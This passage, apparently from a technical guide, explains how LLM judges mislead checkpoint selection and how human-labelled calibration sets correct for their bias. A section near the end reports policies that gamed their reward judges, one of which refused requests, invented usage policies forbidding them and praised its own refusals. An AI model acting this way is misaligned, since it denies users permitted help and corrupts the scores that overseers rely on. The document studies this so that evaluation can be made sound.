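Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The fourth column counts how many of the 23 pairings with a clear user preference also had a clear judge preference. The last column shows how much higher the judge scored Anthropic's systems than users did.

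The last column explains much of the second. Users ranked the three Anthropic systems in the last three places. Haiku and Flash-Lite marked those systems down even further, which left the human order almost intact, while Opus, Sonnet and Luna marked them up, which disrupted it. So the two best judges may have been no less biased than the others. Their biases happened to match the votes, and they might do worse on a different set of systems. Judges favouring their own provider's systems can't alone explain the pattern, since Haiku, an Anthropic model, marked the Anthropic systems down and Luna, an OpenAI model, marked them up. Flash-Lite also favoured the systems of its own provider, Google, but users had ranked those first and fourth.

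The study also tested a common precaution, trusting a conclusion only if a judge from another provider reaches it too. For the three low-cost judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, this raised the average share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%. All of the gain came from screening out Luna's mistakes. When Luna had to agree with either of the others, seven of the eight shared conclusions were right, but the developer would have had no conclusion on the other 15 pairings. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairings and were wrong on the same one, so requiring them to agree removed no mistakes. Without human votes, a developer can't tell whether requiring two judges to agree has screened out mistakes or made no difference.

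Collecting more verdicts did not make the poor judges reliable. The researchers drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts per pairing and checked how often each sample favored the same system as the full set of human votes. With 25 verdicts, Haiku and Flash-Lite matched the human result at least 95% of the time on 22 of 23 pairings. Human votes needed samples of 50 or more to reach that standard on eight pairings, because individual users are noisy. Sonnet did not reach it at any sample size on six pairings, Opus on eight and Luna on 16. We would expect this pattern from a judge whose errors favor particular systems.

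Luna's poor result may reflect its setting more than the model, because it ran with reasoning turned off while Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly. The researchers had also planned to use a sixth judge, but dropped it after seeing the Anthropic judges' results because they had not opened the hosting account it required. The ranking is coarse because it covers only nine systems. Random errors at each judge's own rate could have produced any of the five tau values, but could not easily have produced the consistent leanings toward particular providers.

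### One vote is not the truth

The formula for the observed win rate treated the human choice as correct, but a single vote may reflect a careless click or an unusual taste. In the same study, the three low-cost judges all disagreed with the user on 15.8% of the comparisons where each picked a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%.

That could mean the judges share a bias, but noisy votes would produce the same result. Suppose three judges are perfect and users pick the worse answer 15% of the time. All three judges disagree with the user on the same 15% of comparisons, and each appears to have a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. With one vote per comparison, the researchers could not tell which explanation was correct. They lean partly toward noisy votes because, once they pooled the votes for each pairing, the three judges shared only one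 wrong conclusion.

They also cite a September 2026 analysis by the Arena team, in which twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the user agreed only 60.6% of the time. Part of the disagreement may come from different standards. Users vote for what they like, and the researchers suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation. A developer who wants to please users should rely on their votes, while one who wants accurate medical advice may prefer the model's judgment.

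### Why close candidates are harder to rank

Developers mostly choose among similar models, which are the ones judges rank least accurately. Gao, Liu and colleagues kept only pairs of systems whose Chatbot Arena ratings differed by less than a threshold, then gradually lowered the threshold. They excluded pairs that human votes could not separate. Agreement with the human ranking fell sharply for almost every judge. For GPT-4o on AlpacaEval's prompts, tau dropped by about 0.25 when the ratings were within roughly 40 points, which means the judge put an additional one in eight pairs in the wrong order. A 40-point lead corresponds to a 56% win rate, which would be a large improvement from one checkpoint to the next.

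The formula shows why. The true gap shrinks as candidates get closer, but the judge's leanings need not shrink with it. Suppose the slope is 0.5 for every candidate and the rate of unearned wins varies from candidate to candidate with a standard deviation of three points. Even with unlimited prompts, the judge would misorder pairs this often:

| True gap in win rate | Average observed gap | Chance of the wrong order |
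|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 10 points | 1% |
| 10 | 5 | 12% |
| 6 | 3 | 24% |
| 2 | 1 | 41% |

Judge errors may distort the ranking less among checkpoints from the same run, because these tend to be written in the same style and so lead the judge to make the same errors. The risk is greater when comparing different runs. In the running example, a judge might order candidates 1 to 4 correctly among themselves, and candidates 5 to 8 as well, but place the second run too high because the higher learning rate made its answers longer. Checking the average answer length of each run takes a minute and would catch this particular error.

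### Ranking policies and choosing answers

A judge that ranks policies well may still be poor at picking the best of several answers to one prompt. Suppose a judge is right on 60% of pairs and its errors favour neither policy. A policy with a true win rate of 60% would then have a measured win rate of 52%. Over 5,000 prompts, the judge would rank that policy above its opponent 99.8% of the time, because its errors average out. It would still pick the better answer to any single prompt only 60% of the time.

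In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, which many teams would accept, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the overall agreement came from differences in answer quality between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scoring answer to each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have given.

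Ties caused much of the loss. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores in 67% of cases. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, having it compare the answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. But with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer once, both for GPT-4.1 mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

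Conversely, a judge can be right about most single pairs and still misrank policies, as JuStRank warned. Gao, Liu and colleagues used the same human judgments to rank their judges twice, once by accuracy on single pairs and once by how well the judges ordered whole systems. The two rankings differed substantially. A developer who picks a judge from a table of answer-level accuracies is therefore relying on a test of a different skill from ranking policies.

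## Checking and correcting the judge with human verdicts

A developer can find out how a judge errs by having people judge some of the same pairs of answers. The pairs with both human and judge verdicts form a *calibration set*. It shows which candidates the judge favours, and several methods use it to estimate what each win rate would have been if people had judged every pair. These methods remove the judge's bias but widen the margin of error, sometimes so much that the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

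### Drawing the calibration set

The simplest sound procedure is to pick prompts at random from the selection set and have people compare each candidate's answer with the reference policy's. The corrections assume that the judge errs as often on the pairs people label as on the rest. If people label only pairs where the judge seemed unsure, its error rates will look higher than they are. The raters should not know which model wrote an answer or what the judge decided. They should be people whose preferences the developer cares about, such as users or, for medical questions, doctors.

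Suppose that people label 100 of the 500 prompts for candidates A and B, the pair whose order a length-biased judge reversed. Rounded to whole prompts, typical results would be:

| People preferred | Judge preferred | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Candidate | 44 | 44 |
| Candidate | Reference policy | 14 | 8 |
| Reference policy | Candidate | 10 | 17 |
| Reference policy | Reference policy | 32 | 31 |

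The judge agrees with people almost equally often on both candidates, but the middle rows show that its errors favor B. For A, it misses 14 wins that people recorded and counts 10 that they did not, a net loss of 4 points. For B, it misses 8 and wrongly counts 17, a net gain of 9 points.

A judge can agree with people often and still provide no information. If a candidate truly wins 90% of its comparisons, a judge that always picks it agrees with people 90% of the time. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with agreement rate $r$ can put a win rate too high or too low by as much as $1-r$. At 75% agreement, two candidates' true win rates must therefore differ by more than 50 points to guarantee that the judge ranks them correctly. Even at 99% agreement, they must differ by more than 2 points.

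Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with confidence intervals, and comparing the models on Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is the slope in the formula for the observed win rate, and a large difference in J suggests that the judge treats two models differently. But similar values of J are little evidence that it treats them alike, since J is about 0.5 for both A and B.

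The net error is a more direct check on the ranking. It differs by 13 points between A and B, with a margin of about 14 points if the errors are independent, so 100 labels per candidate are not quite enough to establish even this large a bias. Comparing specificities would take many more labels, because the difference is 10 points and the margin is 19. The margin is wider because only the prompts that the candidate truly lost count towards specificity.

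### Working back from the observed win rate

The formula for the observed win rate also works in reverse. If the developer knows the judge's error rates, solving it for the true win rate $w$ gives

$$w=\frac{w_{\text{obs}}+\text{spec}-1}{\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. The judge's observed win rates are 54% for A and 61% for B. With each candidate's own error rates, the correction recovers the truth:

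$$\text{A: }\frac{0.54+0.75-1}{0.75+0.75-1}=58\%,\qquad \text{B: }\frac{0.61+0.65-1}{0.85+0.65-1}=52\%.$$

Human labels are expensive, so a developer may be tempted to estimate one sensitivity and one specificity for all the candidates. Averaging the rates for A and B gives 0.80 and 0.70, and the results are

$$\text{A: }\frac{0.54+0.70-1}{0.50}=48\%,\qquad \text{B: }\frac{0.61+0.70-1}{0.50}=62\%.$$

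B's false lead has grown from 7 points to 14. No number of labels would fix this, because a pooled correction subtracts the same amount from every observed win rate and divides by the same number. As long as the judge is better than chance, the correction can't change the order of the models and can only widen the gaps between them, including gaps that favor the worse model.

Fiedler found this with real models. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, the judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J could have been chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval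 that excluded zero.

A developer who knows why the judge treats candidates differently can take a middle course. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups of answers, such as short and long ones, and correcting within each group. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60 when the candidate's answer is longer than the reference answer, and a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90 when it is shorter. If length is unrelated to which answer people prefer, a candidate whose answer is longer on half the prompts has A's error rates, and one whose answer is longer on five-sixths of them has B's.

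The developer can now pool the labels of all the candidates within each length group. The judge gives B 66% of the prompts on which its answer is longer and 36% of the others. The correction turns both figures into 52%:

$$\frac{0.66+0.60-1}{0.50}=\frac{0.36+0.90-1}{0.50}=52\%.$$

This works only if length is the whole explanation. If the judge also likes B's tone, some of the bias remains.

### The uncertainty in the correction

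The error rates are themselves estimates. Let $m_1$ be the number of labelled pairs in which people preferred the candidate and $m_0$ the number in which they preferred the reference policy, and let the observed win rate come from $n$ other prompts. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected win rate as

$$\frac{1}{(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)^2}\left[\frac{w_{\text{obs}}(1-w_{\text{obs}})}{n}+\frac{(1-w)^2\,\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0}+\frac{w^2\,\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}\right].$$

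Only the first term shrinks as the number of judged prompts grows. The factor in front multiplies every term and equals 4 when the judge's J is 0.5.

With 100 human-labelled prompts and 400 others, the 95% margin of error on candidate A's corrected win rate is 19.6 points. Unlimited judge verdicts would reduce it only to 17 points, while using the 100 human verdicts alone would reduce it to 9.7. The corrected gap between A and B is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 27.

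Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than using the same human labels directly. With unlimited judge verdicts and equal sensitivity and specificity, the judge has to be right more than 85.4% of the time, even for a candidate with a win rate near 50%. With 90% accuracy, the correction is more precise for true win rates between 17% and 83%. In their test on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the pairs labelled, the 95% intervals for six models contained the human win rate at least 95% of the time. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate checkpoints.

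The correction's advantage over its rivals is that it stays valid when the candidate wins more or less often in the calibration set than in the selection set, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. A developer could therefore reuse last month's labels on this month's checkpoints. But the assumption of equal error rates failed for A and B, so the developer would still need a few new labels to test it.

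### Correcting the average instead

A simpler approach avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Let $h$ be the human verdict on a pair and $j$ the judge's. The true win rate is the average of $h$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[h]=\mathbb{E}[j]+\mathbb{E}[h-j].$$

The developer can estimate the first term on the right from all the prompts, since the judge has scored them all, and the second from the labelled ones. The estimate is the judge's win rate plus the average human-minus-judge difference. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. For B, the estimate is 61% minus 9 points, or 52%. Ties need no special treatment, because $h$ and $j$ can each be 1, ½ or 0.

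The judge helps only when the labelled prompts are not typical. If they are typical, as in the table, the estimate equals the human win rate on those prompts. If the judge gave B 61% of the labelled prompts but only 59% of all 500, the labelled prompts apparently favoured B slightly more than the full set did, and the estimate falls to 50%.

A noisy judge doesn't deserve that much trust, so the tuned version of the method moves the estimate only part of the way:

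$$\hat w=\bar h_{\text{lab}}+\alpha\,(\bar j_{\text{all}}-\bar j_{\text{lab}}).$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ ignores the judge, and $\alpha=1$ gives the simple version. The same formula appears in older work on simulation as the method of control variates. The variance is smallest when $\alpha=\operatorname{Cov}(h,j)/\operatorname{Var}(j)$, which the developer can estimate from the labelled pairs. For B, this value of $\alpha$ is about 0.52, which gives an estimate of 51%.

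With the best $\alpha$, $m$ labelled prompts out of $n$, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the human and judge verdicts, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h)}{m}\left[1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)\right].$$

The part outside the brackets is the variance from the human labels alone, so apart from the small error in estimating $\alpha$, the tuned method can't do worse than they do. For candidate A, $\rho^2$ is about 0.25, and the methods compare as follows:

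| Method, with 100 human labels and 500 prompts | Centred on | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 54% | 4.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction with A's own error rates | 58% | 19.6 |
| Human verdicts alone | 58% | 9.7 |
| Judge's win rate plus average difference | 58% | 9.7 |
| Tuned version | 58% | 8.7 |

The tuned version makes 100 labels worth about 124.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this order holds generally. With large samples, the simple difference method has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and the tuned version is at least as good as any standard alternative when verdicts are wins or losses. Fitting the win rate, sensitivity and specificity together by maximum likelihood does equally well.

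The paper also tests the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pairing. It treats a random 10% of the votes (41 to 49) as labels and repeats this 1,000 times. The average 90% interval was 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction, 35 to 44 with the simple difference and 27 to 30 with the tuned version. All of these are wider than the interval of about 23 to 26 points that the usual formula gives for 41 to 49 human votes alone. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and seem to have contributed nothing here.

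Fiedler's biology questions are a harder test. The tuned method correctly put Gemma ahead of Qwen, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7, when the true lead was 4.8. No correction is dependable when J is close to zero.

### How many labels a judge can save

When the judge reads many more prompts than people do, the variance formula reduces to a simple rule. The developer can reach the same precision with a fraction $\rho^2$ fewer human labels. For a candidate with a true win rate of 50% and a judge that is right equally often in both directions, the savings are:

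| Judge's accuracy | Human labels saved |
|---|---|
| 65% | 9% |
| 75% | 25% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 81% |

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured the savings for pairs of models with at least 100 human votes each. They used GPT-4 and three reward models as judges, turning the difference between two reward scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. The average savings were:

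| Judge | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |

A reward model with 2 billion parameters saved almost as many human votes on Chatbot Arena as GPT-4 did. Fine-tuning on existing human votes helped a good deal, even though none of those votes involved the model under test. The savings matched the formula almost exactly, so a developer can label a small sample, compute $\rho^2$ and decide whether the judge would save enough votes to be worth using.

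Human labels on 100 prompts for each of eight candidates cost \$1,200 at \$1.50 per comparison. A 12.2% saving is worth about \$146. The 8,000 verdicts from GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost roughly half that, so the net gain is small compared with the cost of human labelling.

Dorner and colleagues ask whether a cleverer method could do much better, and prove that it mostly can't. Their result applies under these conditions:

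- human and judge verdicts each have only two possible values;
- the developer picks the pairs to label at random;
- the estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, with no model of how they depend on the prompt;
- the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its own task.

If the first three conditions hold, no method can beat the tuned estimate, so $\rho^2$ limits the saving in human labels. If the last condition also holds, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels, however many verdicts it supplies.

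The last condition makes most sense for tasks such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is as hard as giving one, so a new model that is better than its judge automatically meets the condition. For win rates, the condition compares the judge's agreement with people to the candidate's true win rate, which are rather different quantities. Candidate A wins 58% of the time and the judge agrees with people 75% of the time, so the theorem doesn't cover A, but the low correlation still limits the saving to about a quarter. The theorem would cover a candidate that beats a weak reference policy 85% of the time, unless the judge agreed with people more often than that.

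A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the evaluated model can save more human verdicts. If it makes half as many mistakes, the gain is at most fourfold instead of twofold. Dorner and colleagues found gains below twofold in nearly every case they tried, including GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench. With ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, the only exception was strong models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat.

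### Bayesian calibration

The formulas so far give a point estimate and a margin. A Bayesian method gives a distribution for the true win rate and lets the developer include earlier knowledge about the judge. *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents one based on the Rogan-Gladen formula.

For candidate A, the judge recognised 44 of 58 true wins and 32 of 42 true losses, and it gave A 270 of all 500 prompts. Starting from the assumption that every rate is equally likely, these counts lead to the distributions

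$$\text{sens}\sim\text{Beta}(45,15),\quad \text{spec}\sim\text{Beta}(33,11),\quad w_{\text{obs}}\sim\text{Beta}(271,231).$$

The method draws one value from each distribution, puts the values into the formula, and repeats this thousands of times. One draw might be a sensitivity of 0.78, a specificity of 0.71 and an observed win rate of 0.55, which gives a true win rate of 53%. The next might be 0.70, 0.80 and 0.53, which gives 66%. The estimate is the mean or peak of the results, and their spread shows the uncertainty. A weak judge is also a problem here, because draws in which sensitivity and specificity add up to nearly 1 produce absurd win rates.

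A developer who has measured the judge on earlier candidates could start from narrower distributions. This reduces the spread, but it brings back the pooling problem if the new candidates differ from the old ones.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use a related idea for very small calibration sets. They fit the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a range that is plausible given the labels, by default a 75% Bayesian interval. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods that treat all prompts alike. Sorting the prompts by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately did better, with errors up to about 30% lower than the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest.

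Gao and colleagues also adapt the Dawid-Skene model, which estimates the accuracy of several judges from their agreements and disagreements, with or without human labels. Both their methods improved win-rate estimates on six datasets of stories, summaries and answers to instructions. The basic Dawid-Skene model assumes that judges err independently, but language models often make the same mistakes. Without human labels, the Dawid-Skene estimates can then reflect the judges' shared bias instead of the correct verdicts.

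### What the judge can show without human labels

Without human labels, the developer can't learn the true win rates. An observed 54% is consistent with a true 58% and a judge that is right three-quarters of the time, or with a true 54% and a perfect judge. The developer may still be able to recover the order of the candidates, because a judge that is better than chance preserves it if its error rates are constant. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that, with two-level scores and unlimited data, two judges and four candidates are enough to recover the order, even if each judge treats its own answers differently.

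With three or more levels, even constant error rates don't guarantee the order. They prove this for scores of single answers, but the same algebra applies to wins, ties and losses. Suppose a judge reports these results for two candidates:

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate if the judge is perfect | Win rate if it reports half of all true ties as wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate C | 50% | 10% | 40% | 55% | 50% |
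| Candidate D | 45% | 24% | 31% | 57% | 45% |

In the last column, D's true tie rate is 48%, double the reported 24%, because 24 of its 45 percentage points of reported wins were really ties. C's win rate falls much less because C ties less often. Both explanations apply equally to C and D but rank them in opposite orders. Both also fit the judge's verdicts perfectly, so more of those verdicts can't show which is right.

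Vossler and colleagues respond by varying the assumptions and reporting how the ranking changes. A developer can do a simple version by hand. If J is 0.5 for both A and B, B's observed 7-point lead would be fully explained if the judge gave B unearned wins at a rate 7 points higher than A's. A difference of that size is quite possible, because B writes longer answers and the judge is known to favor length. The developer should therefore not choose B without asking people.

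### Dividing a fixed number of human labels

Suppose the developer can afford 600 human comparisons, which cost \$900. Dividing them among all eight candidates would give each win rate a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is too wide to choose by. It makes more sense to use the judge to remove the weakest candidates and the human comparisons to choose among the leaders.

The variance formula shows how to split labels between two leaders. Let $v_k=\operatorname{Var}(h_k)(1-\rho_k^2)$ be the variance per label that remains after using the judge on many prompts. The variance of the gap between the candidates is $v_1/m_1+v_2/m_2$, and for a fixed total it is smallest when

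$$\frac{m_1}{m_2}=\sqrt{\frac{v_1}{v_2}}.$$

For A and B this ratio is almost exactly 1. Even if using the judge reduced the labels needed by a quarter for one candidate and not at all for the other, the best split would be only 54 to 46. An equal split is therefore good enough. It also lets people label the same prompts for every finalist, so that an unusually easy or hard prompt affects them all.

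When two candidates remain, people should compare them directly, because this makes better use of each label than comparing each candidate with the reference policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A has about a 96% chance of being ahead of B after 200 direct comparisons. If people instead used the same 200 labels to compare the candidates with the reference policy, the chance would be about 80%, assuming independent results.

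This suggests dividing the budget into thirds:

1. Choose four finalists by judge win rate, taking the top two from each training run in case the judge favours one run. Have people compare each finalist with the production model on the same 50 random prompts.
2. Estimate each finalist's win rate with the tuned method and keep the best two. Have people compare these two directly on 200 other prompts, and choose the winner.
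3. Have people compare the winner with the production model on 200 prompts from the set kept for the final report.

The equal thirds are a rule of thumb. The opening stage is the weakest, because 50 labels leave a margin of 12 to 14 points on each win rate. If three finalists are close, the developer should keep all three and split the direct comparisons among the three pairs. If one is far ahead, the second stage can be shorter and the last one longer. With 200 labels, human verdicts alone give the last stage a margin of 6.8 points, so a measured win rate of 58% would be just enough to show that people prefer the new model to their current one.

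## Selecting repeatedly during training

A developer who picks the wrong model for release can go back and pick another. But if the chosen model is also the starting point for more training, every later candidate inherits its tendencies, including any that raise its win rate without improving its responses.

Developers choose among models repeatedly in three situations. In early stopping, they compare checkpoints during a run and end it when the results stop improving. In a search over settings, they use the best candidate's learning rate or data mixture to guide the next trials. In staged training, they start the next round from the best candidate's weights. Staged training carries the most risk because the next round inherits that candidate's behaviour as well as its training recipe.

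Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, trained small models on up to nine sources of preference data, one after another. After each source they selected a checkpoint, which became both the starting point for the next stage and the reference for measuring that stage's changes. A model trained on all nine sources had therefore gone through nine selections.

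### A loop that can keep the current model

Before the first round, the developer reserves prompts for the final report, stores a copy of the production model as a fixed reference, and decides on the vetoes, which are checks that can disqualify a candidate whatever its win rate. Each round then runs as follows:

1. Train K candidates from the current model, varying the seed, settings or data.
2. Run the cheap vetoes and drop every candidate that fails one.
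3. Have the selection judge compare each remaining candidate with the current model on the selection set, in both answer orders. The candidate with the highest win rate becomes the challenger.
4. Have the judge compare the challenger with the current model again, on prompts that no earlier step has used.
5. Run the remaining vetoes on the challenger.
6. If the challenger passes and clearly wins more than half of the fresh comparisons, make it the current model. Otherwise, keep the current model.
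7. Compare the current model with the fixed reference, and every few rounds have people judge a sample of the same pairs.
8. Stop when two rounds in a row bring no replacement, when the human win rate falls while the judge's rises, or when the budget runs out.

After the last round, people compare the final model with the production model on the reserved prompts.

Step 6 matters because the highest of several win rates is inflated. If eight candidates are exactly as good as the current model and their errors are independent, at least one will score above 50% in 99.6% of rounds. Without this step, the loop would replace its model in almost every round, even though no candidate was better.

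With 500 fresh prompts, no ties and a 5% risk of a false alarm, "clearly" means a win rate of at least 53.7%. The chance of passing depends on the challenger's true win rate:

| True win rate against the current model | Chance of replacing it |
|---|---|
| 49% | 2% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 51% | 12% |
| 53% | 38% |
| 55% | 72% |

The rule makes selection more stable, but it also rejects most small improvements. Over ten rounds in which each challenger is only as good as the current model, there is still a 40% chance that at least one replaces it. Such a replacement does little harm by itself, since the new model is no worse than the old one. The more serious problem is a challenger that the judge overrates, because it will pass on the fresh prompts too.

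### How the judge's errors accumulate

A candidate's measured win rate combines its true win rate, the judge's bias for or against it, and chance. Picking the candidate with the highest measured rate selects for all three. The effect of chance doesn't carry over to the next round, but the judge's bias does, because the new candidates write like the model they were trained from.

If the parts vary normally, choosing the best of K candidates changes any part $c$ by an average of

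$$\kappa_K\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(c,\text{score})}{\operatorname{SD}(\text{score})},$$

where $\kappa_8=1.42$, as in the formula for the winner's curse. Animal breeders use the same calculation to predict how selecting for one trait changes another. With eight candidates and 500 prompts, chance has a standard deviation of about 2.24 points, and each round has these average effects:

| Spread of true win rates | Spread of the judge's leaning | Correlation between them | True gain | Unearned gain |
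|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 point | 0 | +1.80 points | +0.45 points |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.14 | +0.57 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.09 | +0.37 |

Early in training, candidates differ a lot in quality, so most of the gain in measured win rate is real. Later, the quality differences shrink and the judge's bias determines more of the selections. In the last row of the table, whatever the judge overrates also makes answers worse, as padding might. The measured win rate then rises while true quality falls, much as in reward-model overoptimisation. Using more prompts would speed up the decline, because it would reduce the random noise that otherwise weakens the bias's effect on selection.

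### How strong the pressure is

The strength of this selection has a simple formula. Imagine ranking every model that a training recipe could produce by the judge's score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of K independent candidates has density $Ku^{K-1}$ at position $u$, so its KL divergence from a random candidate is

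$$\int_0^1 Ku^{K-1}\log\!\left(Ku^{K-1}\right)du=\log K-\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

For eight candidates this is 1.20 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), by Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, proves that the same formula for how far picking the best of n answers shifts the distribution is only an upper limit. Earlier papers had treated it as exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same limit differently. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice. If only two outcomes are possible and equally likely, the shift can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws there are. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are not independent draws, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to them, but picking one of eight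 can't shift the distribution by more than log 8, or 2.08 nats, compared with picking one at random.

The shifts add up over rounds. Ten rounds with eight candidates each produce a total shift of 12 nats over the whole sequence of choices. To reach 12 nats in one round, the developer would have to train about 460,000 candidates and pick the best, instead of training 80 over ten rounds.

Training directly on the judge's verdicts applies much more optimization pressure than selection does. One round of selection uses 8,000 judge calls to choose among eight models, and that choice carries at most three bits of information about the judge's preferences. In reinforcement learning, every verdict can change the weights. The policies in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained for up to 1,200 steps with at least 1,024 judged answers per step, or more than 1.2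 million in all. Training can also build up a new trick from small accidental successes, while selection is limited to behaviour that some candidate already shows.

Training also depends on the judge's ability to tell apart answers to the same prompt, and a judge that ranks whole models well may do this poorly. Landesberg expects this weakness to make reinforcement learning slower or noisier, but bases this on an analogy and ran no training experiments.

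### What policies learn from a judge

In the same experiments, the researchers studied direct training. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the true judge of quality and used its scores to train smaller judges, which then supplied the rewards for three policies.

When the small judges scored answers without reasoning, every policy eventually exploited them. Most policies reached the maximum training score of 9 while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and neither a penalty for departing from the starting model nor giving the judge a written rubric for each prompt prevented it.

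Small judges trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning seemed to solve the problem. The scores gpt-oss-120b gave the policies now rose too, slowly at first and then rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers found the reason by reading about 100 answers from one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It consistently refused the user's request, invented a usage policy that forbade exactly that request, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. Even with instructions rewritten to warn against this trick, gpt-oss-120b still scored such answers highly.

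The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. The model scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1. A version trained with a pairwise judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3, then a leading reasoning model. This version added requirements to its answers that it met and its opponent did not, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

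A developer who used GPT-4.1's verdicts to choose a checkpoint from that run would probably have kept one of the worst. Accuracy tests would not have identified the safer judges either. One non-reasoning judge with a rubric agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than a reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet only training with the non-reasoning judge produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored poorly.

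### Keeping training, selection and testing apart

If the training signal, the selection judge and the final test share a weakness, the developer cannot detect it. The selection judge should therefore differ from whatever supplied the rewards, and the final test should differ from both.

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The researchers improved reward models by generating 64 answers to a prompt with a policy, picking the best and worst with an existing preference model, and adding that pair to the training data. To test whether the new reward models led to better policies, they used GPT-4 and the Autorater, a separate pairwise judge they trained on human preferences from the test set. Both judges compared the policy's answers with the starting model's on 1,000 prompts, in random order.

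Selecting by the Autorater's win rate protects against the quirks of one reward model, but less well against the tastes of the people who supplied the labels, because the Autorater was trained on the same kind of human data as the reward model. If those people overrated long answers, both models probably learned to do so. GPT-4 was a useful second check because its judgments came from a different source.

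*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly separates selection from testing. Each of three trained judges ran a knockout among eight answers to a prompt, and a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, then compared the winning answers with a fixed set of reference answers. Answers picked by the weakest judge won 55.6% of the creative-writing comparisons, and those picked by the best won 7.6 percentage points more. Had each judge graded its own picks, the results would have shown little about which judge chose better.

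A judge from a separate model family may still be too weak to use. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) describes choosing GLM-5.1 partly because it was unrelated to the models under test. On three sets of pairs with known answers, it was right on 14 of 20, 12 of 20 and 26 of 40. The paper calls all three results clearly above chance, but random guessing would get at least 12 of 20 right about a quarter of the time. Only the combined result, 52 of 80, is convincing. The developers rejected another judge for getting 10 of 20 right on the mathematics pairs, but that is only four fewer than GLM-5.1, a small difference for such a decision.

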